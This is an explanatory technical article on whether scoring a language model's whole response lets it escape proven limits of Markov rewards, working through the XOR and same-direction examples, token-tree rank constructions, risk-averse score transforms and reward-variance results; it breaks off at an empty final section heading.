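# Why whole-response rewards for language models escape Markov limits but not scalar ones

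## How language models are trained on a score for the whole response

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward that rates the result, and adjusts to earn higher rewards. Developers use this method to turn a raw language model, which only continues text in the manner of its training data, into one that answers questions or solves mathematics problems. Since 2021, several theorems have shown that the most common kind of reward in the theory, which depends only on the current step of a task, cannot express certain goals. Developers of language models usually score the finished response instead of each step of writing it. This seems to exempt their systems from the theorems, but whether it does depends on which features of a reward the proofs use.

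### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt, x, is the text a model starts from, such as a question or a conversation so far. The model produces its response, y, one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each point it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and everything already written, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. Writing stops when the draw yields a special end-of-sequence token. The probability of a whole response is then a product, which Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write in this form:

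π(y | x) = π(y₀ | x) × π(y₁ | x, y₀) × π(y₂ | x, y₀, y₁) × …

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France. If the model produces "Paris" as the first token with probability 0.9 and then stops with probability 0.8, the one-word response "Paris" has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The policy π is the model viewed as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The same policy may produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next, so ranking policies is a separate task from ranking responses. Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, so a policy assigns each prompt a lottery over complete responses.

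### Where the score comes from

A whole-response reward, R(x, y), is one real number computed from the prompt x and the complete response y. Its source depends on the task.

A program can score answers that are checkable. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, Murphy (2025) explains that the program compares the final answer with the known one for mathematics and runs a set of tests for code. It gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program gives 0 to a long, mostly sound derivation with a slip in its last line, and 1 to a bad derivation that happens to reach the right number.

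No such program exists for summaries or poems. There, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements, and then train the language model against its scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the standard recipe. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model produces a score r for each response, and a formula due to Bradley and Terry turns the gap between the scores into a predicted choice:

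P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that each will be chosen half the time. If one scores a point higher, the formula predicts that it will be chosen 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of the predictions, and a single score of 3.2 means nothing on its own.

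The reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. It processes the prompt and response together and computes the score from its internal state at the last token, which can carry information from every earlier token. Training used relatively few prompts at first. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT largely adopted, used about 33,000 to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. Later recipes combine reward models with checks on whether answers are correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model at length on reasoning problems with checkable answers, and in a final stage combined those checks with reward models for general preferences.

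Some developers also score parts of a response. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes outcome-level rewards, which are zero until the last token, from step-level rewards, which assign a score at the end of each reasoning step, and from token-level rewards. Step-level rewards give more frequent feedback, but Murphy notes that the models producing them are typically harder to learn. A single answer to a single prompt still usually gets one score at the end.

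### The average that training maximises

A policy produces many different responses, so one response's score cannot serve as the policy's grade. Training therefore aims at an average:

J(π) = E[R(x, y)]

The E stands for expected value. J(π) is the policy's expected score, meaning the average it would get over infinitely many responses, each to a prompt drawn at random from the training distribution. If a checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, J(π) is the success rate. A policy that solves a certain problem on seven runs out of ten has an expected score of 0.7 on that problem.

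There are far too many possible responses to compute this average exactly, so trainers estimate it from samples. In one widely used family of algorithms, which Han and Hu analyse, the policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and the trainer subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score. If four responses score 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75, so the successes get +0.25 and the failure gets −0.75. These differences act as multipliers in the update, which makes the successful responses more probable and the failure less probable. In the basic version of the method, every token in a response gets the same multiplier, whether or not it contributed to the result. Trainers commonly also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which depends on the policy's probabilities as well as on the text it generates.

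### Decision processes, and what "Markov" demands

The theorems about what rewards can express come from an older setting, the Markov decision process, which describes a task as a series of steps. At each step, the task is in some state and the agent (the system under training) chooses an action. A transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function gives a number.

Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat set to 70°F. The state is the temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the transition rule is the physics of how the room warms and cools. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Suppose the room starts at 65°F and gains two degrees a step while the heater runs. Over four steps the temperatures are 65, 67, 69 and 71, and the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the return, which is their sum, is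 2. Many tasks also have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, the return for the same run is 0.81 + 0.73, or about 1.54. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it gives a higher return for reaching the target sooner. The agent aims to maximise the expected return.

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which began the recent run of theorems, allows exactly those inputs and explicitly excludes history. The thermostat's reward is Markov. A reward of 1 for a warm room, given only if the heater has come on at most three times today, is not, because the temperature alone doesn't show how often the heater has come on. Adding that count to the state makes the reward Markov. Murphy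 notes in a footnote that the Markov assumption about an environment can always be met in principle, because the state can be enlarged until it holds the entire past. Whether a reward is Markov therefore depends on how the state is defined.

Text generation fits this framework in two ways. Lambert treats the whole response as a single action, so the episode has one step and no transitions. Alternatively, each token can be treated as an action that extends the state, which is the sequence of tokens so far, including the prompt. Any token in the vocabulary can come next, so the possible sequences form a tree, called the "token tree" here. The reward is zero until the end-of-sequence token, when it equals R(x, y). Han and Hu point out that the expected return on the token tree equals J(π), so the training objective is the same under both descriptions.

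That equality holds only if there is no discount. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), which uses the same token-by-token set-up, notes that practitioners often leave discounting out because there are no intermediate rewards to weigh. Discounting would make a correct answer worth less simply for being longer. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer of a hundred tokens would be worth about 0.37, and the same answer in ten tokens about 0.9.

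### The inference under test

Behind the theorems stands a claim of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, the reward hypothesis: every goal or purpose amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". Abel and colleagues set out to test how much of it holds for Markov rewards, and proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them. For language models, a quick way out suggests itself:

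1. The theorems concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action.
2. The score of a response depends on its full token history.
3. Therefore the theorems do not apply to language models.

The claim about the theorems' scope is fair. Abel and colleagues list the restriction to Markov rewards first among their assumptions. They leave rewards that depend on history to future work, partly because they doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, given how fast the number of possible histories grows with length. Developers now routinely train language models on rewards of this kind. Murphy confirms that most of the literature assumes that reward depends on the current state and action or on the latest transition.

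A response's score depends on all of its tokens, but it is still a Markov reward on the token tree, where the current state is the full token history. Language models are distinctive because the score is based on everything in the prompt and the response. The argument is better stated this way than as a contrast between Markov and non-Markov rewards.

Even with this repair, the argument has a gap. A proof that Markov rewards have some limit may hold because they are Markov, or because of another feature that they share with every reward in ordinary use. In the second case, non-Markov rewards in ordinary use would have the same limit. There is reason to suspect this of risk-sensitive tasks, one of three classes of task that *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers when it works out what Markov rewards can express. Risk aversion concerns how good and bad results are spread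 over many runs, and it is not obvious why a better memory of earlier steps within one run would help a reward express it.

The wording of the reward hypothesis separates three properties that the inference blurs, and moving to whole-response scores affects them unequally. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines the hypothesis phrase by phrase. "Received" concerns the information used to compute the reward. In the paper's subjective setting, where the signal has to come from the agent's own experience, a Markov reward must be computable from the most recent experience alone. "Scalar" means that the reward is one real number, and "expected value" means that the objective is an average.

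| Property | Markov reward | Whole-response reward |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward can see | Current state and action, perhaps the next state | The prompt and every token of the response |
| Form of the output | One real number | One real number |
| What training maximises | The average return | The average score |

Bowling and colleagues distinguish the Markov limits from the scalar ones mathematically. In their framework, preferences must satisfy four conditions before the average of any single number can represent them, even a number computed from the complete history. A Markov reward requires a fifth condition. A reward that can depend on the complete history doesn't require the fifth, but it still requires the other four.

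A rule such as "the last sentence must not contradict the opening one" is easy to write for a scorer that reads the whole response, but awkward to express through a reward based on only the latest few words. But the scorer must still return a single number. If one response is more helpful and another is more honest, their scores must either rank one above the other or tie. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this limit to the reward hypothesis itself, because accepting it excludes goals with incomparable options, which can be neither ranked nor called equal, and goals with incommensurable values, which have no common measure.

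The expected score J(π) doesn't reflect how much scores vary between runs, even when the scorer sees the whole response. Suppose one policy always writes a response worth 0.6, while another writes a response worth 1 on 60% of runs and 0 on the rest. Both have an expected score of 0.6, so training to maximize J(π) doesn't favor either policy, although a hospital choosing a system to draft discharge notes might care a great deal about which one it gets.

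## What was proved about rewards that see only the current step

Abel and colleagues ask whether a Markov reward can always express the task a designer has in mind. In their setup, Alice, the designer, wants Bob, a learning agent, to do a task. Bob does whatever earns the highest expected return, and Alice can give him only a reward function, so she has to translate her task into one.

Whether a reward based only on the current step can express a task depends on what counts as a task. If a task is a single policy with a fixed action for each state, a suitable reward always exists, giving 0 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, call the problem "rather trivial" under this definition. The definition leaves out a lot that a designer might care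 about. Abel and colleagues describe a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" specifies the best behaviour, but it doesn't rank standing still above walking into the fire.

### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues therefore let Alice specify a task in three richer ways. Bob always starts in the same state, s₀, and V(π) is the expected return of policy π from s₀. Each policy is deterministic, so it picks a single action in each state.

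| Kind of task | What Alice specifies | When a reward realises it |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | The good policies; all others are bad | Strict version: the good policies tie for the highest value and every bad one has a lower value. Looser version: every good policy has a higher value than every bad one |
| Policy ordering | A ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked | The values V(π) match every ranking and tie that Alice specified |
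| Trajectory ordering | A ranking of sequences of N states and actions, which may also leave pairs unranked | The returns of the sequences match every ranking and tie that Alice specified |

A trajectory ordering can express a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within twenty. It is the closest of the three to how human raters compare two finished responses.

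The main result, Theorem 4.1, is that for each kind of task there is at least one environment-task pair that no Markov reward realises. One counterexample of each kind is enough to prove this, so it doesn't follow that most tasks are inexpressible, or that any particular task is. Skalse and Abate note that the paper offers counterexamples but no general conditions that separate the expressible tasks from the rest.

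### Policies that differ only where Bob never goes

Two small examples show how a task can fail. Both have two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The policy π₁₂ takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and the other three policies are named the same way.

In one example, Alice accepts only π₂₁. Both π₂₁ and π₂₂ take a₂ in s₀, so Bob never reaches s₁, the only state where the two policies differ. He behaves the same way under either one, so no reward Alice chooses can give π₂₁ a higher value than π₂₂.

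Even a reward computed from the full history would fail here, because the two policies produce identical histories and so receive the same return. Bowling and colleagues describe this as a preference about impossible outcomes. Their framework excludes such preferences by assumption, because it compares policies only through the histories they produce. The equivalent for language models would be to prefer one of two models because of what it would write after an opening that neither ever produces. No score on their responses can reflect that preference. A developer could put the opening into a prompt, but that changes the environment.

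### The XOR task

In the other example, Bob moves from s₀ to s₁ and back whichever action he takes. Alice accepts π₁₂ and π₂₁ and rejects π₁₁ and π₂₂, so Bob must use each action in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues compare the task to XOR ("exclusive or"), the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

All four policies follow the same route, so each value is the sum of what Bob earns in s₀ and what he earns in s₁. Let u₁ be his total discounted reward from s₀ if he takes a₁ there, and u₂ his total if he takes a₂. Let w₁ and w₂ be the same totals for s₁. Then:

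V(π₁₂) = u₁ + w₂

V(π₂₁) = u₂ + w₁

V(π₁₁) = u₁ + w₁

V(π₂₂) = u₂ + w₂

The two acceptable policies add up to u₁ + u₂ + w₁ + w₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones:

V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) = V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂)

Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with value v. The right-hand side must then equal 2v. Since no policy's value can exceed v, π₁₁ and π₂₂ must each have value v. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the two bad ones optimal too. The looser version of the task also fails, because if each acceptable policy beat each bad one, the left-hand side would be larger than the right.

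For instance, if u₁ = 5, u₂ = 3, w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 2, the good policies tie at 7, but π₁₁ gets 9 and π₂₂ gets 5. If Alice changes the rewards to lower π₁₁ to 7 while keeping the good policies at 7, π₂₂ rises to 7.

The same argument shows that a reward based only on the current step cannot express some trajectory orderings. Suppose each run lasts two steps, and Alice ranks the two runs that use both actions above the two that repeat one. Each return is again a term for the first step plus a term for the second, so the two pairs of runs have equal total returns, as before. Memory does help here, because a reward that depends on both steps can give 1 to the mixed runs and 0 to the others. But the problem returns when the two choices are answers to separate prompts.

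Abel and colleagues also show that no reward that sees only the current step can express the XOR task, whatever the transition rule or discount factor. Unlike the sums above, the relevant step in their proofs does not depend on a fixed route. It shows that Bob can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing his action in one state at a time, without ever lowering his expected return. If a reward realises Alice's set, each such change from a good policy must lead to another good policy, so single-state changes must connect all the good policies without leaving the set. But to get from π₁₂ to π₂₁, Bob must change his action in both states, and the only policies in between are π₁₁ and π₂₂, which Alice rejects.

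### Always moving in the same direction

Markov rewards also fail to express a more natural task, for the same reason. Bob moves on a grid, and the state is his position (x, y). Alice wants him always to move in the same direction but doesn't mind which, so she accepts four policies: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward gives these four a higher value than all the others.

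Skalse and Abate prove an exact condition that explains why. A set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward only if it consists of every policy that chooses from a fixed set of allowed actions in each state. If the always-left policy is optimal, "left" must be allowed in every cell, and the same holds for the other directions. Every direction is then allowed in every cell, so a policy that zigzags across the grid is also optimal.

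In Abel and colleagues' summary of their work, Alice wants Bob to go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way Bob was already going, and his position doesn't show that. If the state also recorded his last move, a penalty of 1 for each change of direction would express Alice's task.

### Testing a task with a linear program

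Abel and colleagues give algorithms that determine whether a Markov reward can realise a given task in a given finite environment, and that output such a reward if one exists.

The method starts by counting how often a policy uses each action in each state. A use at step t counts as γ to the power t, and ρ(s, a) is the expected total for action a in state s. The policy's value is then:

V(π) = Σ R(s, a) × ρ(s, a)

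The sum runs over all pairs of state and action. The counts depend on the policy and the environment, so the algorithm can compute them before any reward is chosen. Only the rewards are unknown, and each is multiplied by a known count, so requiring one policy to have a higher value than another gives a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest possible margin between good and bad policies. A Markov reward can express the task if and only if that margin is positive.

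Comparing every good policy with every bad one could take a very long time. Even four states and three actions allow 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm checks only the bad policies that differ from a good one in a single state. In this example, each good policy has at most eight such neighbours. This is enough because any path of single-state improvements from a bad policy into the good set must pass through one of these neighbours. The running time is polynomial, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. For orderings, the input includes Alice's list of comparisons, which may be enormous.

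The rewards must be free to take any real value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem with only finitely many possible rewards, such as 0 and 1, is NP-hard, so no efficient general solution is known.

The counts also explain the XOR failure geometrically. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, treats each policy's counts as the coordinates of a point. A single Markov reward can put all the good policies above some threshold and all the bad ones below it exactly when the smallest convex region around the good points doesn't overlap the one around the bad points. In the XOR task, the four points form a parallelogram with the good policies at opposite corners, so the two regions are its diagonals, which cross. Miura solves the task with two rewards, each with its own threshold, that together require the discounted count of a₂ to lie between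 2 and 8. At γ = 0.9, that count is 0 for π₁₁, 10 for π₂₂ and about 5 for each of the good policies.

### How often random tasks fail

Abel and colleagues tested whether failures are rare by running the algorithm on 200 random tasks for each data point, each task being a set of acceptable policies. The environments usually had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a randomly chosen transition rule, and the sets usually contained two policies. They varied one feature at a time, such as the number of states or the number of acceptable policies.

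In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the sets grew larger, and more sets were expressible under the looser version of the task than under the strict one.

The expressible share fell as a set's "spread" rose, meaning that its policies differed more from one another. To vary the spread, the researchers picked a reference policy at random and made the others by flipping a weighted coin in each state, switching to a random action on heads. With a low chance of heads the policies were nearly identical, and with a high chance they had little in common. The menu condition predicts the fall in the expressible share. If two good policies differ in one state, the menus allow only those two. If they differ in three states, the menus allow eight policies, six of which Alice rejected.

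Abel and colleagues warn that the trends probably depend on their choice of environments. The experiment also used random sets of policies, which are unlike the tasks that people set. It therefore shows that failures are common among arbitrary tasks, but not how often designers encounter them.

A second experiment tested whether Bob can learn from a reward the algorithm produces. It used the grid with the fire, where Bob slips sideways on 35% of his moves, and Alice accepted two policies that are very cautious near the fire. With the designed reward, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, quickly found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour on average over 50 runs.

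### The assumptions, and what counts as a state

Abel and colleagues list the assumptions behind these results. Scoring a language model's whole response removes the assumption about history but keeps most of the others.

| Assumption | When a language model gets one score for the whole response |
|---|---|
| The reward does not depend on history | No longer holds: the scorer reads every token |
| The reward is deterministic | Holds if the same response always gets the same score |
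| Policies are deterministic | Fails, but because the model draws tokens at random, whatever the scoring method |
| The environment is finite | Holds if responses have a maximum length |
| The discount factor is part of the environment | Holds, usually with no discounting |
| The value from the start state decides whether a reward realises a task | Holds, with the expected score as the value |
| Effects of the reward on the learning process do not count | Unaffected |

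Allowing random policies doesn't make Alice's problem easier. It gives her more policies to rank, and if no reward fits her ranking of the deterministic ones, none fits a longer ranking that includes it. Choosing the prompt at random makes no difference either. Abel and colleagues show that adding an opening state that leads to the others with the right probabilities has the same effect.

The theorem depends on the choice of states, which Abel and colleagues treat as fixed before Alice chooses a reward. Adding the last move to the state makes "always move in the same direction" expressible, just as adding a count to the thermostat's state made its reward Markov. Bowling and colleagues report that a later paper by Abel and others resolves the XOR example by using a richer state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* (2022), Abel and colleagues suggest using their algorithms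 to detect when a state description is too limited for the task.

The idea of repairing a task by changing the state is much older than the theorem. In the mid-1990s, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove's *Rewarding Behaviors* described an algorithm that converts a decision process with a history-dependent reward, written in a suitable form, into an equivalent process with a Markov reward. The new process can have far more states. In a grid with four directions, recording the last ten moves multiplies the number of states by about a million. The token tree needs no such conversion because its states already record the full history.

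## Why scoring the whole response lets any ranking of responses be expressed

A Markov reward can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because the agent's position doesn't show which way the agent moved before. When a language model writes a response, the state is the entire text so far, which includes every earlier choice. A reward can therefore express any consistent ranking of responses.

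### The token tree

In the token tree, each state is a prefix (the prompt plus every token written so far), and each action adds one token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the process so that adding a given token to a given text always produces the same result. The only randomness comes from the choice of prompt and the model's sampling of tokens.

The state has to be the whole prefix. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a text so far ends in "quick brown", the token "brown" alone holds too little of the history to be the state.

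Suppose the vocabulary contains only "yes", "no" and the end token, and a response can have at most two words. There are then seven possible responses: an empty one, two of one word and four of two words. Each response is a single path from the prompt to an end point. Unlike routes on a grid, many of which can lead to the same cell, these paths never meet again once they separate, because two texts with different first words remain different however they continue.

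A reward for single steps can reproduce any score for the whole response by giving R(x, y) at the end-of-sequence token and zero before it. This reward is Markov because the final prefix contains both the prompt and the response. Recent work, such as *Hista and Numca* (2026) on estimating the value of unfinished responses, treats this as the normal set-up.

This is consistent with the theorem of Abel and colleagues, which concerns only some combinations of environment and task. In the token tree, a Markov reward can always express one kind of task, a ranking of complete runs.

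### Numbering the ranks

Developers cap the length of responses, so each prompt has finitely many possible responses. Suppose Alice ranks all of them, perhaps with ties. She groups tied responses together and numbers the groups from 1, starting with the worst. She then sets R(x, y), the reward for response y to prompt x, to the number of y's group. One response scores higher than another exactly when she prefers it, and tied responses score the same. She can number the responses to each prompt separately because R also depends on x.

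If Alice leaves some pairs unranked, she first completes the ranking. She finds a group that she has not placed above any other. There is always one, because otherwise she could keep moving to a worse group until, with finitely many groups, she returned to one she had already passed, which would then be worse than itself. She gives this group the number 1, then repeats the step with the remaining groups, numbering them 2, 3, and so on. Every group gets its number before any group she ranks above it, so the scores respect all her comparisons.

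For example, if Alice says only that a sonnet and a haiku each beat a limerick, the limerick gets 1, and the other two get 2 and 3 in either order. The scores now rank the sonnet against the haiku, although she did not. Abel and colleagues' definition allows this, because the returns need to match only the comparisons she made. The construction fails only for circular rankings, such as sonnet above haiku, haiku above limerick and limerick above sonnet, because no set of numbers can match them.

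A discount factor γ below 1 doesn't change the result. If a response has T tokens, including the end token, discounting multiplies its final reward by γ^(T − 1). Setting the final reward to R(x, y) divided by that factor cancels the discount, which is possible because the prefix shows how long the response is. At γ = 0.99, the final reward for a correct answer would be about 1.09 at ten tokens and 2.70 at a hundred, and both would equal 1 after discounting. At 10,000 tokens it would have to be more than 10⁴³, so leaving out the discount is much more practical.

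Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) reach a related result in a more general setting in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One of them, "Functions from Trajectories to Reals", can give each complete run any real number and ranks policies by the average. A whole-response score is an objective of this type. They prove that such objectives can express exactly the same policy orderings as the average of f(G), where G is an ordinary Markov return and f can be any function.

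The proof uses step rewards that give every run a different return. Suppose there are nine tokens, worth 1 to 9, and the discount factor is 0.1. A response made of tokens 3, 7 and 4 then has a return of 3 + 0.7 + 0.04 = 3.74. The digits identify the response, so the function f can map this return to whatever score the response should have. The return is a sum of simple step rewards, but f need not be a sum. It may have to change erratically between nearby returns, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that relying on it may limit the result's practical significance.

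### British or American throughout

Suppose a model has to write the phrase "the colour of the theatre" and may use either British or American spelling, as long as it is consistent. It chooses British (B) or American (A) spelling first for "colour" and then for "theatre". Alice ranks BB above BA, and AA above AB.

Take a reward that scores each position separately, with r₁ for the first choice and r₂ for the second. To match Alice's ranking it must satisfy:

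r₁(B) + r₂(B) > r₁(B) + r₂(A), so r₂(B) > r₂(A)

r₁(A) + r₂(A) > r₁(A) + r₂(B), so r₂(A) > r₂(B)

These two conditions contradict each other. In the second position, British spelling would need a higher reward than American spelling when the first is British, and a lower one when the first is American, but each spelling has only one reward value. The task of always moving in the same direction has the same structure.

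A reward that depends on the prefix can give 1 for a British second choice after a British first choice, 1 for an American second choice after an American one, and 0 otherwise. A whole-response score can make the same distinction by giving 1 at the end if both choices are British or both are American, and 0 otherwise.

Scoring slightly more than one token at a time may not be enough. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) analyses the response distribution that maximises a reward, and assumes that the reward is a sum of terms for adjacent tokens. If each word is one token, "colour" and "theatre" are never adjacent, so each term depends on at most one of the two spellings and the contradiction returns. The task doesn't need the full prefix, though, because one extra bit of state recording the first spelling would be enough. Subramani and colleagues include such a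 method in their comparison. It is called the reward machine, and it adds a small memory to an ordinary reward. The token tree records the full prefix, so the designer doesn't have to know in advance which facts will matter.

### Rewards and Q-functions

Rafailov and colleagues also prove a result about the tree that connects rewards to the model's probabilities. It concerns the optimal Q-function, which gives the total future reward for adding a particular token to a particular prefix and then continuing optimally. In the spelling task, after a British first choice, its value is 1 for a British second choice and 0 for an American one. After an American first choice, the values are reversed.

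Their version includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which they call the reference model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty, and "best" takes the penalty into account. The optimal policy then picks token a after prefix s with probability:

π*(a | s) = e^((Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β)

V*(s), the value of the prefix, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives both spellings equal probability after a British first choice. The optimal policy then chooses the British spelling again 73% of the time, and more than 99.9% of the time if β is 0.1.

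Rafailov and colleagues prove that for a fixed reference model and β, token-level rewards and optimal Q-functions match one to one. The proof works backwards from the ends of the responses. At the last token there is no future, so the reward there settles Q*. One token earlier, the value of what follows is already settled, so the reward settles Q* there too, and this continues back to the prompt. In the other direction, the reward follows from the Q-function:

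r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − β log π_ref(a | s) − V*(s′)

Here π_ref is the reference model and s′ is the next prefix. The backwards argument works because a text that grows with every token never returns to an earlier state. Rafailov and colleagues note that their proof doesn't hold for all decision processes.

Every language model is therefore optimal for some token-level reward, because the raw numbers it converts into token probabilities can serve as Q*. This is true even of a model that writes nonsense, so being optimal for some reward doesn't show that a model is good. Rafailov and colleagues add that the reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

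### Risk aversion by bending the score

Responses can be scored by numbering their ranks, and many choices of numbers work, since the scores 1, 2 and 3 give the same ranking as 1, 2 and 100. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards ordinarily allow almost no such choice, so they cannot express a common form of risk aversion.

In one of their examples, a policy that reliably earns 5 may be preferable to one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists model such a preference by applying a concave function, which rises more and more slowly, to the earnings before averaging them. With the square root, the safe policy averages 2.24 and the risky one 1.66. An agent that maximises expected return would choose the safe policy if there were another Markov reward whose returns equalled the square roots of the original ones.

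Theorem 2 in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that there is no such reward. Suppose two Markov rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5. Then their returns, G₁ and G₂, satisfy:

G₁ = b × G₂ + a, with b > 0

The only possible changes are therefore affine. They multiply all the returns by the same positive factor and add a constant, which doesn't affect preferences between policies. The theorem rules out the standard concave functions (exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic).

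Applying a nonlinear function to each step's reward can break ties between runs. Let γ = 0.5, and suppose each step can earn 0, 1 or 2. A run that earns 2 once and then 0 forever has a return of 2. A run that earns 1 forever also has a return of 2, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Replacing each reward with its square root gives the first run 1.41 and leaves the second at 2. The runs no longer tie, so the new return cannot be a function of the old one. When γ is at least 0.5, discounted sums of two step rewards can take every value between their minimum and maximum, so ties like this are common, and together they rule out every change except affine ones. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem also holds below 0.5, but practical discount factors are typically 0.9 or more.

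The obstacle arises because rewards from separate steps add up. On the token tree, only the last step is rewarded, so there are no separate rewards to add. Skalse and Abate identify this exception: if the process is a tree, the new return can be any transformation of the old one. They consider the exception unimportant because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward would lead to different behaviour in another environment. Both objections are weak for a single response to a single prompt, because the environment is the rule that each new token goes at the end of the text, which every designer knows and which never changes.

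A developer can therefore replace R(x, y) with f(R(x, y)) for any function f. The two earlier policies for drafting discharge notes tie on expected score, because one always scores 0.6 and the other scores 1 on 60% of runs and 0 on the rest. If the developer trains on the square root of the score instead, the steady policy's expected reward is 0.77 and the erratic one's is still 0.6.

If a checker gives only 0 or 1, however, an increasing f only stretches and shifts the two values, so it cannot make training more cautious. An increasing f also doesn't change the best possible policy, which always gives a top-ranked response whatever the exact scores. But it can change how imperfect policies rank, and training in practice produces only imperfect policies. This is why Skalse and Abate judge a reward by how it ranks all policies and not only by which one is optimal. No choice of f can produce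 a tail-risk measure, such as the average over a policy's worst 5% of responses, because such measures don't score each response on its own.

### A reward that exists can still be hard to use

The proof that a suitable score exists relies on a list of responses too long for anyone to write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of exactly 100 tokens. Developers instead use a reward model, which predicts scores for texts outside its training data and may get them wrong. Subramani and colleagues say that when an objective can be any function of the complete run, it is generally intractable to optimise.

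Even a score that ranks every response correctly may train a model very slowly if its variance is low, meaning that the model's likely responses get similar scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the cube root of the initial variance, averaged over training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long.

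Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart their scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This second proof assumes a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every response, and exact calculations in place of samples. In experiments with ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters, they also found that variance affects how fast the reward rises, and that training on a substitute reward with higher variance could work better than training on the true one.

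Numbering the ranks gives an accurate score with low variance. Almost all of the 10⁴⁷⁰ texts are gibberish. If Alice ranks the gibberish strictly too, and a developer rescales her numbers to a fixed range such as −1 to 1, then everything a competent model is likely to write scores within a tiny band at the top. Spreading out the top scores would keep the ranking and restore the variance. But, as in the square root example, it would also change how a steady policy's average score compares with an erratic one's.

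Another difficulty is that a single reward at the end doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) notes that this also makes it hard for a model to explore alternatives effectively. Chan and colleagues divide the score among the tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which show how heavily it drew on each token. In one version, the shares add up to the original score, so the ranking of responses doesn't change. They report faster and more stable training in three settings, including dialogue.

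Rafailov and colleagues found signs that a model can learn from whole-response preferences which tokens deserve credit. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000, and changed the entry-level job to a management position. The token-level rewards implied by the trained model's probabilities changed mainly at the two false details. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies.

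More recently, *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) changes the score itself by rewarding an attempt at a mathematics problem for each step of a reference solution that it reaches. The total rises from 0 to 1 over a successful attempt and may level off where an attempt goes wrong. This gives feedback long before the final answer, but it also changes the ranking, because two failed attempts that would both have scored 0 may now get different scores.

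## Where agents and long conversations bring the limits back

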